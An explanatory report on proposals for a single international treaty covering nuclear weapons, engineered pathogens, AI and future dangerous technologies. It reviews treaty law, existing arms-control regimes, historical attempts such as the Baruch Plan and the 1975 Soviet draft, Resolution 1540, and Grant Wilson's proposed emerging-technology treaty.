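# Could one international treaty cover nuclear weapons, AI and future dangerous technologies, and what happens if a major power stays out?

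## What would a single framework be, and what rules exist now?

A single framework would be one international agreement covering several technologies that could each cause death on a global scale: nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and inventions that do not exist yet. No such agreement is in force. Governments have dealt with these dangers in separate treaties, each with its own members and sometimes its own inspectors. Lawyers and researchers have proposed one agreement to replace these treaties or sit above them, and the Soviet Union proposed a version of this to other governments in the 1970s.

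The proposal raises two obvious doubts. A warhead, a virus and a computer program have little in common physically, so a rule that works for one may be useless for another. The agreement might also achieve little if the United States, China or Russia stayed out. These major powers matter most here because the arsenal, industry or research of each is large enough for its conduct alone to change the risk. The way treaties work allows any of them to stay out.

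### How a treaty binds a state

International law has no legislature that can impose a rule on an unwilling country. A treaty binds the states that agree to it, its parties, and the procedure for agreeing is itself the subject of a treaty, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), which the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office published in the year it took effect. (The United States has signed the Vienna Convention and never ratified it, though American officials treat much of it as binding custom.)

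A state normally joins an arms treaty in two steps. It first signs the agreed text, which signals support but is not yet consent to be bound. The treaty's duties apply only when the state ratifies, by depositing a formal document after obtaining whatever approval its constitution requires. Until then, a signatory must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that did not sign in time can accede instead, which has the same effect as ratifying.

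Most treaties contain an entry-into-force clause specifying how many states, or which ones, must ratify before anyone has duties under the treaty. The choice of clause determines how much power a reluctant government holds. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, usually called the nuclear ban treaty, required fifty ratifications from any states, so it could take effect without the agreement of any state with nuclear weapons. Honduras supplied the fiftieth ratification in October 2020, and the treaty took effect 90 days later, according to *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, a guide from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit.

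By contrast, the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 specific countries ratify it. Nine of them still have not, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), so the treaty is not in force despite 179 ratifications. If a treaty has no entry-into-force clause and the negotiating states have not agreed on another rule, the default is even stricter, because every state that negotiated the text must consent first.

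Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no duties or rights for an outside state unless that state consents. Article 52 makes a treaty void if a government obtained consent to it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter, but it does not mention economic pressure.

The one real exception is that a treaty rule can become customary international law, which states come to accept as binding on everybody. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) notes that this has happened with the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The Protocol therefore applies even to countries outside the later conventions. But custom usually takes a long time to form, so it would be a weak thing to rely on for a technology that is a few years old.

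A state's right to leave a treaty depends on the treaty's text. Article X of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) lets a party withdraw on three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council if it decides that extraordinary events have threatened its supreme interests, as Zee News explained in *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke*. The withdrawing state judges for itself whether its reasons qualify. If a treaty has no exit clause, a party normally cannot leave unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. In those cases, it must give at least twelve months' notice.

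### Three designs

The most literal version would be one treaty with the same duties for every technology it covers, such as declaring dangerous work, admitting inspectors and refraining from certain uses. A state could not join for some technologies and not others. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, a party may withdraw only from the whole treaty unless the text or the parties allow otherwise, so a government that wanted to drop its AI duties would have to drop its nuclear ones too. That would deter some withdrawals but make those that still happened much more harmful.

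The other rule is that an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. If a single treaty were amended in 2040 to cover a new technology, members that declined the amendment would remain under the old text, and there would in practice be two treaties. The founders could instead let a majority bind everyone, but each state would have to accept that rule before joining.

A framework convention instead sets general aims and procedures in its main text and leaves the detailed duties to protocols, which are further agreements that states may join separately. One protocol could cover pathogens, another AI, and so on. In disarmament, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons already works this way. Its parties can add protocols for new categories of weapon and have done so for blinding lasers. In their 2019 survey, written at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Rhodes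 and Kemp also describe the limits of this method. The great powers had shown a lack of interest in negotiations under that convention on lethal autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a human decision. The option to add protocols does not oblige a reluctant government to accept one.

Either of these would count as a single framework. The alternative, which exists now, is separate treaties with separate bodies. Governments did not always separate them. The Geneva Protocol dealt with chemical and biological weapons together, and each got its own convention only decades later. Separate treaties let negotiators fit the rules to each technology, and if one treaty collapses, the others may survive. But nobody is responsible for anything the treaties don't cover. Rhodes and Kemp found no central body with the power to foresee global catastrophic risks or coordinate responses to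 them.

### The separate rules in late 2026

In the table, a state that has signed but not ratified a treaty counts as outside it. "Inspections" means visits by an international body to check compliance. Verification consists of inspections, declarations and remote monitoring.

| Technology | Main agreement | Year | Number of parties | Inspections | Important states outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
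| Nuclear weapons: spread to new states | Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | In force 1970 | 191 | Yes, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | India, Pakistan, Israel; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Nuclear weapons: possession and use | Nuclear ban treaty | In force 2021 | 75 | None of its own; parties keep their IAEA inspections | All nine nuclear-armed states |
| Nuclear tests | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Adopted 1996, not in force | 179 ratifications | Only after entry into force; a monitoring network already operates | United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Egypt, Iran |
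| Biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention | In force 1975 | At least 187 | None | Israel, Egypt |
| Chemical weapons | Chemical Weapons Convention | In force 1997 | 193 | Yes, by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Israel, Egypt, North Korea |
| AI | Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Opened for signature 2024, not in force | 1 ratification, 21 signatories | None | China and Russia (not signed); United States (signed only) |

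AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports 191 parties to the NPT, a figure that includes North Korea, whose status remains in dispute. TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* reports 193 for the chemical convention, the largest membership in the table. The 179 states that have ratified the test ban are not strictly parties, because a party is a state for which a treaty is in force, and the test ban is not yet in force.

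The United States, China and Russia all belong to the NPT and to the biological and chemical weapons conventions. None of them has joined the nuclear ban treaty. The United States and China have not ratified the test ban treaty, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. All three accept the NPT but not the nuclear ban treaty because the NPT recognises them, along with two other parties, as nuclear-weapon states, whereas the ban treaty would require them to give up their weapons.

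Joining a treaty also does not necessarily mean that anyone checks compliance. When Rhodes and Kemp surveyed the OPCW, it had around 500 staff and an annual budget of about €70 million, and inspections were central to its work. The biological convention had a support unit of three people and no verification system, and attempts to negotiate one had failed in the early 2000s. A right to inspect does not guarantee access either. Iran, an NPT party, has not let IAEA inspectors into the nuclear sites that the United States bombed in June 2025, according to AP.

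The AI convention is the newest and least developed of the six. It takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including three members of the Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. By October 2026 only the European Union had ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, so the convention cannot enter into force before 2027. It was designed to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, not to prevent catastrophe, so its row in the table should not be read as the AI equivalent of the chemical weapons ban.

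### What "future dangerous technologies" means

People in this debate usually have in mind technologies that could cause a global catastrophe, which Rhodes and Kemp define as the loss of at least a tenth of the world's population. Some already exist in an early or partial form. The most common example is AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all areas. Another is solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for instance with particles in the upper atmosphere. A third is the design of pathogens that spread more easily or kill more often than natural ones. Rhodes and Kemp also list "unknown risks" as a hazard, and these are the hardest for a lawyer to write duties about because nobody can describe them.

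Existing law already covers some future weapons. The biological and chemical conventions rest on a general purpose criterion, a drafting rule that bans any agent, known or unknown, when someone holds it for a forbidden purpose. A nerve agent invented next year is therefore already illegal as a weapon, and the parties have said repeatedly that both conventions cover all scientific advances in their fields. The criterion cannot extend beyond those fields. No existing treaty covers dangers that are not chemical, biological or nuclear, and a single framework would have to fill that gap.

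Most of the candidates are also dual use, meaning that the same materials, tools or skills have peaceful uses. A government may want to ban a weapon outright, but it is much less likely to want to ban a laboratory technique or computer program that its hospitals and companies depend on.

### Four ways a major power can fail a treaty

Besides staying out of an agreement of this kind, a major power can join and cheat, withdraw, or remain a member and block decisions. Of these four options, only cheating is necessarily unlawful.

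Refusing to join is the simplest way to stay out of a treaty. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the first conference to review the nuclear ban treaty, which ended in early December 2026, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The treaty's 75 parties went ahead and agreed on a programme to help people harmed by past nuclear tests. This is partial participation, in which a treaty is in force but states that matter to its purpose are outside it. The test ban has a stricter clause, which lets a single named state keep the whole treaty out of force by refusing to join.

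A state that joins a treaty and cheats gains the standing of a member without accepting the restraint. Britain accuses Russia of doing this under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Britain's November 2026 *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, published by the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, cites the 2018 nerve agent attack in England and the use of riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. Russia denies such charges. If the parties to a treaty agree that a serious breach has occurred, the Vienna Convention allows the others to suspend or terminate the treaty by unanimous agreement. This is a poor remedy for a weapons ban because it weakens the rule the parties wanted to protect.

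States can withdraw from treaties, usually legally. In 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. Iran's parliament put the same step on its agenda in October 2026, though Iran remained a party. Among the major powers, Russia revoked its ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty in 2023 but kept its signature. Once in force, a treaty remains legally binding on the remaining parties even if there are fewer of them than it needed to take effect, but whether it still serves its purpose depends on which states left.

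The last and less noticed method is to block decisions from inside, which any single member can do at the many treaty conferences that require consensus. NPT review conferences need unanimous approval for a final document and last adopted one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). In 2022 Russia blocked the text over its invasion of Ukraine and references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. The 2026 conference failed too, and its chairman did not say who was responsible. The NPT remains in force, but experts cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) believe its legitimacy has diminished. If a single framework had used the same rule in 2022, the quarrel over Ukraine could have held up decisions on pathogens and AI as well.

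## Have governments ever tried to ban future weapons in advance?

Governments have tried since the month the UN General Assembly first met. Their broadest attempts failed. The bans that succeeded each covered only one place such as outer space, one kind of weapon, or private groups such as terrorists.

### The Baruch Plan

The UN General Assembly unanimously adopted its first resolution on 24 January 1946, less than six months after the bombing of Hiroshima. The resolution created a UN Atomic Energy Commission to propose how to eliminate atomic weapons and all other major weapons "adaptable to mass destruction". It did not list those other weapons, so the phrase could have covered ones that nobody had built yet. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed on the wording in Moscow the month before.

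When the commission first met in June, the American delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a plan for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of production, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the safer work. It alone would do research on atomic explosives, so that its scientists would be the first to learn of new methods. This was an early attempt to deal with future inventions, though only in one field. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over its knowledge. Baruch insisted on punishing violators and wanted to stop the permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing the punishment. He also told the delegates that success with atomic weapons might let them control other weapons of mass destruction later.

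The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later by proposing the same steps in the opposite order. States would first sign a ban on making and using atomic weapons and destroy all existing bombs within three months, and controls would come afterwards.

The Soviet government had several reasons to refuse the American version. The United States would have kept its bombs during a transition of unknown length, while other countries opened their mines to foreigners and gave up their own weapons research. Western governments would probably have held a majority in the new authority, and the veto was the Soviet Union's main protection against being outvoted. The Americans objected to Gromyko's version because it required the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, to destroy them before anyone could check whether others were building some.

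In December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members approved a report based on the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote had no effect because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, the country most likely to build the next bomb. The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution endorsing the commission's work in June 1948 and tested its own bomb in August 1949. The Assembly dissolved the commission in 1952.

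Better terms might not have saved the plan. Stalin had made the Soviet bomb project a top priority in August 1945, before the commission existed, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks.

### The 1948 definition

A second UN body, the Commission for Conventional Armaments, was responsible for ordinary weapons, so in August 1948 it defined the weapons it would not deal with. Its definition of weapons of mass destruction lists four known categories: atomic explosives, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical weapons and lethal biological weapons. It also includes any weapon developed later that is "comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or the others, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction* (1979).

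The future clause covers weapons based on how much they destroy, regardless of how they work. That makes it flexible, but someone has to judge whether a new device is destructive enough, and the commission appointed nobody to do so. The definition also did not ban any weapons; it only divided work between two committees. The Soviet Union objected to this division because it wanted to negotiate on atomic and conventional weapons together.

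The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids its parties to put nuclear weapons "or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" into orbit. The treaty doesn't define the term, but American officials told the Senate that it included weapons that might be developed in future. The United States, the Soviet Union and later China all joined, so all three accepted a ban on future weapons of mass destruction, but only in orbit, where none of them had stationed any.

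### The Soviet draft of 1975

The Soviet Union proposed extending such a ban to the whole world. Gromyko, by then foreign minister, sent the proposal to the UN Secretary-General on 23 September 1975, with the draft agreement printed in the United Nations' *Request for the inclusion of an additional item in the agenda* (1975). In his letter, he warned that science had advanced enough for states to build weapons "even more dangerous than nuclear weapons", and that no agreement yet dealt with this.

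Under Article I, parties would agree not to develop or manufacture new types of weapons of mass destruction, or "new systems of such weapons", and not to help any other state do so. The draft did not mention using or possessing the new weapons, presumably because states that never made them would have none. Where the article was to list the forbidden weapons, it had only a note in brackets that negotiations would specify them. If a kind of weapon outside the list emerged after the agreement took effect, the parties would have to negotiate "with a view to extending the prohibition", but nothing in the draft obliged them to reach agreement or to stop work on the new weapon while they talked.

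Article II required each government to enforce the ban on its own territory. Under Article III, a party that suspected another of cheating would first consult that state and, if that failed, could complain to the Security Council and supply evidence. The parties would have to cooperate with any investigation the Council started and help any state the Council found to be endangered by a violation. The draft did not provide for inspectors, declarations or an organisation of its own.

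The Soviet Union, the United States, Britain, France and China each had a veto in the Security Council, so any of them could have blocked action on a complaint against itself or a friendly state. Baruch had wanted to remove this protection in 1946. The complaining state would also have had to find its own evidence of a secret weapons programme, with no right to visit the laboratory.

Article IV protected peaceful research and promised scientific cooperation. Article V committed the parties to negotiate in good faith towards general disarmament, much as the NPT already did.

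The remaining articles would have given special power to the "Depositary Governments", the states that keep a treaty's official documents. The draft left their names blank, but in the NPT and the biological weapons treaty they were the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. Under Article VI, an amendment needed acceptance by a majority of the parties, including all the depositaries, and would bind only the states that accepted it. Any depositary could therefore have blocked an amendment adding new weapons to the list, and any other state could have ignored it. Under Article VIII, the agreement could not take effect until all the depositaries had ratified it.

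Article VII copied the NPT's withdrawal clause almost word for word, so a party could leave on three months' notice by citing extraordinary events. That clause suits a ban on future weapons particularly badly, because a government could cite a rival's scientific breakthrough as an extraordinary event and leave when the ban is most needed.

### The Western reply

The Assembly passed a resolution on 11 December 1975 with the Soviet draft treaty annexed (UN General Assembly, 1975). The draft left the list of banned weapons blank, and disarmament negotiators in Geneva spent the next few years working on it.

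In 1977 the Soviet Union proposed four categories of future weapons to ban: radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion; weapons that use beams of charged or neutral particles; weapons that use infrasound (sound too low for people to hear); and weapons that use electromagnetic radiation to harm living things.

In reply, Western governments accepted the principle that states should prevent new weapons of mass destruction, according to *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"* (2012), a history of the term by W. Seth Carus of the National Defense University in Washington. But they objected that the proposed categories were vague or did not qualify as weapons of mass destruction, and they wanted a separate treaty for each new weapon once someone had identified it.

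The objection about categories was largely right. Radiological weapons were not new, because the 1948 definition already named them. Nobody had shown that infrasound could kill on the scale of an atomic bomb, and "electromagnetic radiation" could describe anything from a radar set to a laser. The term "new systems" was also a problem because it could cover a new missile carrying an ordinary nuclear warhead, and the United States would not accept limits on its missiles through a treaty about weapons that did not yet exist.

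In December 1977 the General Assembly included both positions in Resolution 32/84. Part A followed the Soviet view and asked the Geneva negotiators to continue work on a general agreement, with specific agreements where necessary. Part B followed the Western view. It reaffirmed the 1948 definition and asked the same negotiators to keep new weapons under review and consider treaties on any that were identified. The negotiators never finished a general agreement.

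### How the two approaches have fared

The best argument for the Soviet approach is that a weapon is easiest to give up before generals have built plans around it and companies have contracts to make it. Two bans partly support this. States banned weapons of mass destruction in orbit before anyone had put them there, and in 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army used them widely. But negotiators could describe blinding lasers precisely, and the orbital ban covered a place where states had little to lose. Neither case shows that governments will accept a worldwide ban on weapons that nobody can describe.

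A general ban also needs some way to deal with cheating. The Soviet Union proposed a procedure for complaints to the Security Council. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar procedure, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from secretly running a large biological weapons programme in the 1970s, in breach of that convention.

The Western approach produces clearer duties, because a treaty about one weapon can state what is forbidden and what inspectors may look at. In 1977, for example, states opened for signature a convention against hostile environmental modification, such as deliberately causing floods or earthquakes. Both superpowers joined it. Some of the techniques were still speculative, though the United States had already seeded clouds over South-East Asia to flood enemy supply routes.

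Supporters of this approach can also point to the general purpose criterion, which already covers new pathogens and chemicals. In the half century since the Soviet proposal, no weapon has appeared that governments generally accept as a fifth category beside the four defined in 1948. Waiting to identify a new kind of superweapon before negotiating a ban has therefore not left one without a treaty so far, though the hardest case may simply not have arrived yet.

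The weakness of the Western approach is that governments can identify a weapon without agreeing on a treaty about it. Radiological weapons have been on the list since 1948. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly submitted the main elements of a treaty against them, but no treaty followed. The United States tried again in 2023 as the main sponsor of a resolution, according to the United Nations' *First Committee list of draft proposals for the 78th session* (2023). The resolution called on states not to use or develop radiological weapons and urged negotiations on a binding ban on their use. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts 56 First Committee Texts* records that the Assembly adopted it by 164 votes to 4, with 13 abstentions, and that Russia, North Korea, Iran and Syria voted against it. Russia opposed it even though the Soviet Union had once proposed banning all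 future weapons of mass destruction and had included radiological weapons in its own 1977 list.

Autonomous weapons are a more recent test. After more than ten years of talks, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in November 2026 to spend two more years developing an international instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). They have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, and 163 states had supported a call to negotiate an instrument a month before the November agreement. Meanwhile, armies are free to buy the technology, which is the danger Soviet diplomats described in 1975. A general ban would not have helped much, because most autonomous weapons are far less destructive than an atomic bomb and would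 fall outside the 1948 definition.

A treaty to ban a weapon in advance can stall for reasons other than the method itself. Few armies have ever wanted radiological weapons, so governments felt little pressure to finish a treaty banning them. Autonomous weapons have the opposite problem, since several powerful armies want them. In both cases, negotiators knew what the weapon was but lacked agreement among the states whose support they needed.

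### The resolution that keeps coming back

The Soviet proposal continues as a General Assembly resolution with nearly the same title. Belarus has sponsored it since 1996, according to its delegation's statement to the Conference on Disarmament (Belarusian Foreign Ministry, 2026), and normally submits the text every three years. The ministry says the aim is to prevent an arms race and improve the procedures for watching for new types of weapon.

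The table gives the recent votes. Draft resolutions on disarmament go first to the Assembly's First Committee and then to the full Assembly.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Assembly, December 2020 | 179 | 3 (United States, Israel, Ukraine) | 0 |
| First Committee, November 2023 | 174 | 3 | 1 |
| Full Assembly, December 2023 | 180 | 3 (United States, Israel, Ukraine) | 1 (South Sudan) |
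| First Committee, November 2026 | 177 | Belarus gave no figure | Belarus gave no figure |

The 2020 result comes from the United Nations' *General Assembly, Adopting 66 First Committee Texts*, and the 2026 figure comes from *UN adopted Belarus' resolution on preventing development of new types of WMD*, a report by the Belarusian state outlet SB News. The 2026 text had 20 co-authors, including Russia, China and Pakistan, though the announcement does not make clear whether that count includes Belarus. In both earlier rounds, the full Assembly voted in early December.

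The large majorities are weak evidence of support for a binding ban, because a government can vote for the resolution without giving up any research projects. In the 2023 version, the Assembly asked the Conference on Disarmament to keep new types of weapon under review and to recommend, when necessary, "specific negotiations on identified types of such weapons". It also called on states to consider any such recommendations favourably. By 2020, the Conference had already been deadlocked for two decades.

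The wording also makes the American vote odd, because Western governments asked for negotiations on identified types in the 1970s. The United States is therefore voting against something close to its own old position. It was the only country to explain its vote on the text in 2023, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2023* (2023), a record kept by a disarmament group. In earlier debates in Geneva, American diplomats had argued that wholly new weapons of mass destruction remained hypothetical, and that discussing them distracted from the weapons that states and terrorists already had or wanted.

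That argument was reasonable for infrasound, but it is less convincing as a reason to oppose a review, whose purpose is to find out whether a danger is still hypothetical. No NATO ally joined the United States in voting no in 2023, and none abstained. Ukraine and Israel did not explain their votes that year. Ukraine may have objected more to the sponsor, Belarus, than to the text. Belarus is Russia's closest ally and let Russian troops invade Ukraine from its territory in 2022. But Ukraine had already voted no in 2020, so the invasion cannot be the whole reason.

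### Resolution 1540: one text for three kinds of weapon

In April 2004 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, a single text on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons that binds every UN member. Decades of treaty negotiations had not produced such a text. The Council acted a few months after the exposure of a network run by the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan, which had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

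The resolution concerns "non-state actors", which are people and organisations not acting under the lawful authority of any state. Governments must not help them make, acquire, transport or use the three kinds of weapon or the means of delivering them, such as missiles. Each government must also make these activities a crime and enforce the law. The most laborious duty is to keep account of dangerous materials, guard them physically, and control their export and passage across borders. The measures that count as adequate vary with the material, so the same duty can apply to enriched uranium and to a collection of dangerous viruses.

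Governments have to report to a committee of the Council on what they have done. The committee offers advice and matches countries that need help with others that can provide it, but it has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone. Nearly all UN members have submitted at least one report, but many have still not put all the required controls in place, often because they lack money or trained staff. In 2022 the Council extended the committee's mandate to 2032.

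Resolution 1540 binds every UN member without ratification by national parliaments because it is a Security Council decision, not a treaty. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, and the Council adopted this one under Chapter VII, which deals with threats to peace. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the NPT, yet all three have duties under the resolution. This is consistent with the rule that states are bound only by their consent, since every member consented in advance when it joined the UN.

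Some governments complained that the fifteen countries on the Security Council were making law for the whole world, which is normally done at treaty conferences open to every state. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, voted in favour but said it would not accept inspections of its nuclear arsenal. The resolution does not require Pakistan to accept inspections or any government to give up its own weapons, and it leaves states' rights and duties under the existing weapons treaties unchanged.

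The vote was unanimous largely because of that exemption. The five permanent members all have nuclear weapons, and any of them could have vetoed the text. They agreed to restrain terrorists and smugglers, whom none of them wanted armed, in a text that did not limit their own arsenals.

Resolution 1540 also has no clause on future weapons. To cover AI or some later technology, the Security Council would have to adopt a new resolution with at least nine votes and no veto. That resolution could impose duties on countries that had never agreed to them, but the United States, China or Russia could veto any resolution that would bind them against their will.

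## What do proposals for one catastrophic-risk treaty contain?

The more recent proposals for a single framework came from outside government, unlike the Soviet draft of 1975. Two of them describe legal mechanisms. Grant Wilson, a lawyer at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group, designed a treaty for emerging technologies. Manfred Kohler, who founded the Regulatory Institute, proposed an agreement on existential risks, meaning those that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

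Both men faced a problem the Soviet Union never solved: how to bind states to rules about a technology that nobody can yet describe. They propose letting a panel or a majority of states decide later. The difficulty is that powerful governments would have to accept those decisions before knowing what they were.

### Wilson's treaty for emerging technologies

In *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013), Wilson proposed one treaty to cover bioengineering, AI and nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices 1 to 100 billionths of a metre in size. He thought only bioengineering posed an immediate global danger, but that the other two would pose one later. States could add other technologies to the treaty.

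Wilson gave three reasons for having one treaty, the first being that the technologies are merging. One of his examples is a weapon in which a tiny particle carries a lethal engineered organism and releases it only when it detects certain genetic traits in a victim. AI might also design new organisms or materials. Rhodes and Kemp give this argument some support, since they think unknown risks may be more likely to arise where different fields of technology meet. But the Biological Weapons Convention already bans the weapon Wilson describes, because its general purpose criterion covers any organism held as a weapon. Merging is a stronger reason for a treaty to cover accidents and civilian research, which the convention does not regulate in any detail.

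Wilson also wanted a single forum where the public could decide which risks to accept. This is a weaker reason, since each of several treaties could provide for public consultation. His third and most persuasive reason is that states could deal with a new danger without negotiating a new treaty. Such negotiations are slow even when the subject is narrow. A government first proposed banning blinding lasers in 1986, and the ban took effect 12 years later, according to *Existential Risk* (2017), a report by the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group.

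The legal basis of Wilson's treaty is the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious danger before scientists are certain of it. Existing treaties contain weaker and stronger versions. Under the UN climate convention, states should not use uncertainty as an excuse for delay, but this does not oblige them to do anything. World Trade Organization rules let a country restrict certain imports while the evidence about a health risk is incomplete, so protection varies between countries. The convention on trade in endangered species requires its parties to act in the best interest of the species when in doubt. Wilson chose this binding version because an accident in any one state could harm all the others.

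Wilson accepted that governments would not regulate every speculative danger. His treaty would therefore require action only when the available data gave "reasonable grounds for concern" that a risk was above the acceptable level, a test he took from European Union policy. A body of experts would decide whether the data met this test. Wilson imagined, for example, swarms of tiny robots that search for oil underground. If the experts found such grounds, every party would have to regulate the robots or even prohibit them until researchers knew more. The developers would have to rebut the concern before they could continue.

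For disasters whose probability nobody can estimate, Wilson suggested requiring fairly cheap precautions against the worst outcome, such as a failsafe in any superintelligent AI that controls weapons. Another option was to ban work that could cause such a disaster until scientists could show that the damage would stay below a global catastrophe. For example, he would ban making certain lethal engineered viruses until experts had proved that a vaccine worked.

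The virus example shows the main problem with a strict precautionary rule. In 2011 scientists altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread easily between ferrets. Many researchers argued that they needed the altered virus to prepare a remedy in case a similar virus evolved naturally. If a rule required a vaccine to exist before such research began, it could prohibit the research that leads to the vaccine. Bans can also cause deaths, and Wilson's treaty does not clearly require the experts to count those deaths.

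The experts would have wide powers, similar to those of the US Environmental Protection Agency. They could require permits, set laboratory safety rules, ban a technology outright and punish violators even if no one had been harmed. Laboratories doing sufficiently dangerous work would have to register internationally and open their records to inspectors. Governments would license and track the machines that print DNA, and scientists would have to remove dangerous details from their publications. These measures, none of which were in the Soviet draft, also include limiting each state's high-risk laboratories to the number its regulators could oversee.

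Wilson wanted the body to include lawyers, officials and representatives of civil society as well as scientists, partly because he distrusted scientists who judge their own work. He criticised the European physics laboratory CERN for assessing the safety of its own particle collider. His body would have a similar problem, since the companies building advanced AI employ many of the people who understand it best. The other members could question these experts but might not be able to check their answers.

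The experts would draft a resolution to add a technology or change the treaty, and it would bind every party if a majority or two-thirds of all parties approved it. States could overrule an expert decision only by the same kind of vote, so the decision would stand if governments could not agree. By contrast, the conferences that review the NPT work by consensus, so disagreement leaves the parties with no decision.

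Wilson modeled the vote on the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which states are phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Two-thirds of the parties present and voting can tighten the limits on a chemical that the protocol already controls, and the new limits bind every party. But adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties used this slower method in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in refrigerators. Wilson would let a vote add an entire technology, which is far more than governments accepted in the ozone treaty.

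A major power seems unlikely to agree to this. *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that no major power will preemptively give up developing AI while its adversaries are trying to get ahead. Wilson warned that countries might race each other and neglect safety, and that some would fear putting their own industries at a disadvantage. He proposed that every state accept the same rules, but he offered no way to bring in a state that refused.

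### One hazard, from first warning to binding rule

Governments would first have to negotiate the treaty. Wilson and Baum (2013), in *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, looked for an organisation that could host the talks. Only member states and certain UN bodies can put an item on the General Assembly's agenda, so campaigners would need a government to sponsor them. The World Health Organization could handle pathogens but has no mandate for AI. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had relevant expertise but only 34 members at the time. Wilson and Baum thought a new international body might be best, but warned of "treaty fatigue", because some poor countries cannot afford to administer more agreements and some rich ones do not want to pay for them.

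Suppose governments overcame all this and the treaty had 150 parties. A company in one of them is developing reflective particles for solar geoengineering. At 300 nanometres across, the particles are too large to count as nanotechnology under Wilson's definition, so the treaty does not cover them yet. A scientist at the company then discovers that they would stay in the upper atmosphere for decades and could ruin harvests on several continents. Under Wilson's rules, the case would go roughly like this:

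1. The scientist has to get the warning out. The treaty's reporting duties apply to the technologies it regulates, which do not include this one, so the company's home government could classify the research and keep it secret.

2. If the warning becomes public, the experts decide whether there are reasonable grounds for concern. The home government has no veto here, but it can withhold data and send its own scientists to dispute the finding. Unless the matter is urgent, the experts must also wait for public comments.

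3. The experts draft a resolution to add the technology to the treaty. Under the two-thirds rule, 100 of the 150 parties must vote for it. The home government cannot block the resolution alone, but it can if it persuades 50 others to join it. Those governments would not even have to vote no, because Wilson's threshold counts all parties and an absent state has the same effect as an opponent.

4. If the resolution passes, it binds every party, including those that voted against it. The experts can now prohibit any release of the particles until the company shows that they are safe. The home government can try to overrule them, but it needs a majority or two-thirds of the parties on its side.

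5. The home government has to enforce the prohibition through its own law. Its parliament may refuse to pass a statute, or its courts may refuse to apply the international decision directly. A US federal appeals court took the second course in 2006, when it held that decisions made by the ozone treaty's parties after ratification were not law that American courts could enforce.

6. Citizens can sue. Wilson suggested either special science courts in each country or one international court with the power to issue penalties and injunctions. The first option would leave the case with the courts of the state that had failed to act. The second would be more independent, but Wilson did not explain how the court would make a government obey.

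No government has a legal veto at any of these steps. This is an improvement on the Soviet draft, under which any permanent member of the Security Council could have blocked a complaint. A government could still stop the process at the first step through secrecy or at the fifth by doing nothing. It could also try to leave the treaty, since Wilson proposed no rule on withdrawal.

The company can escape more easily by moving to a state that never joined. Wilson described a similar threat by Richard Seed, an American physicist who said he would clone a human being in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it.

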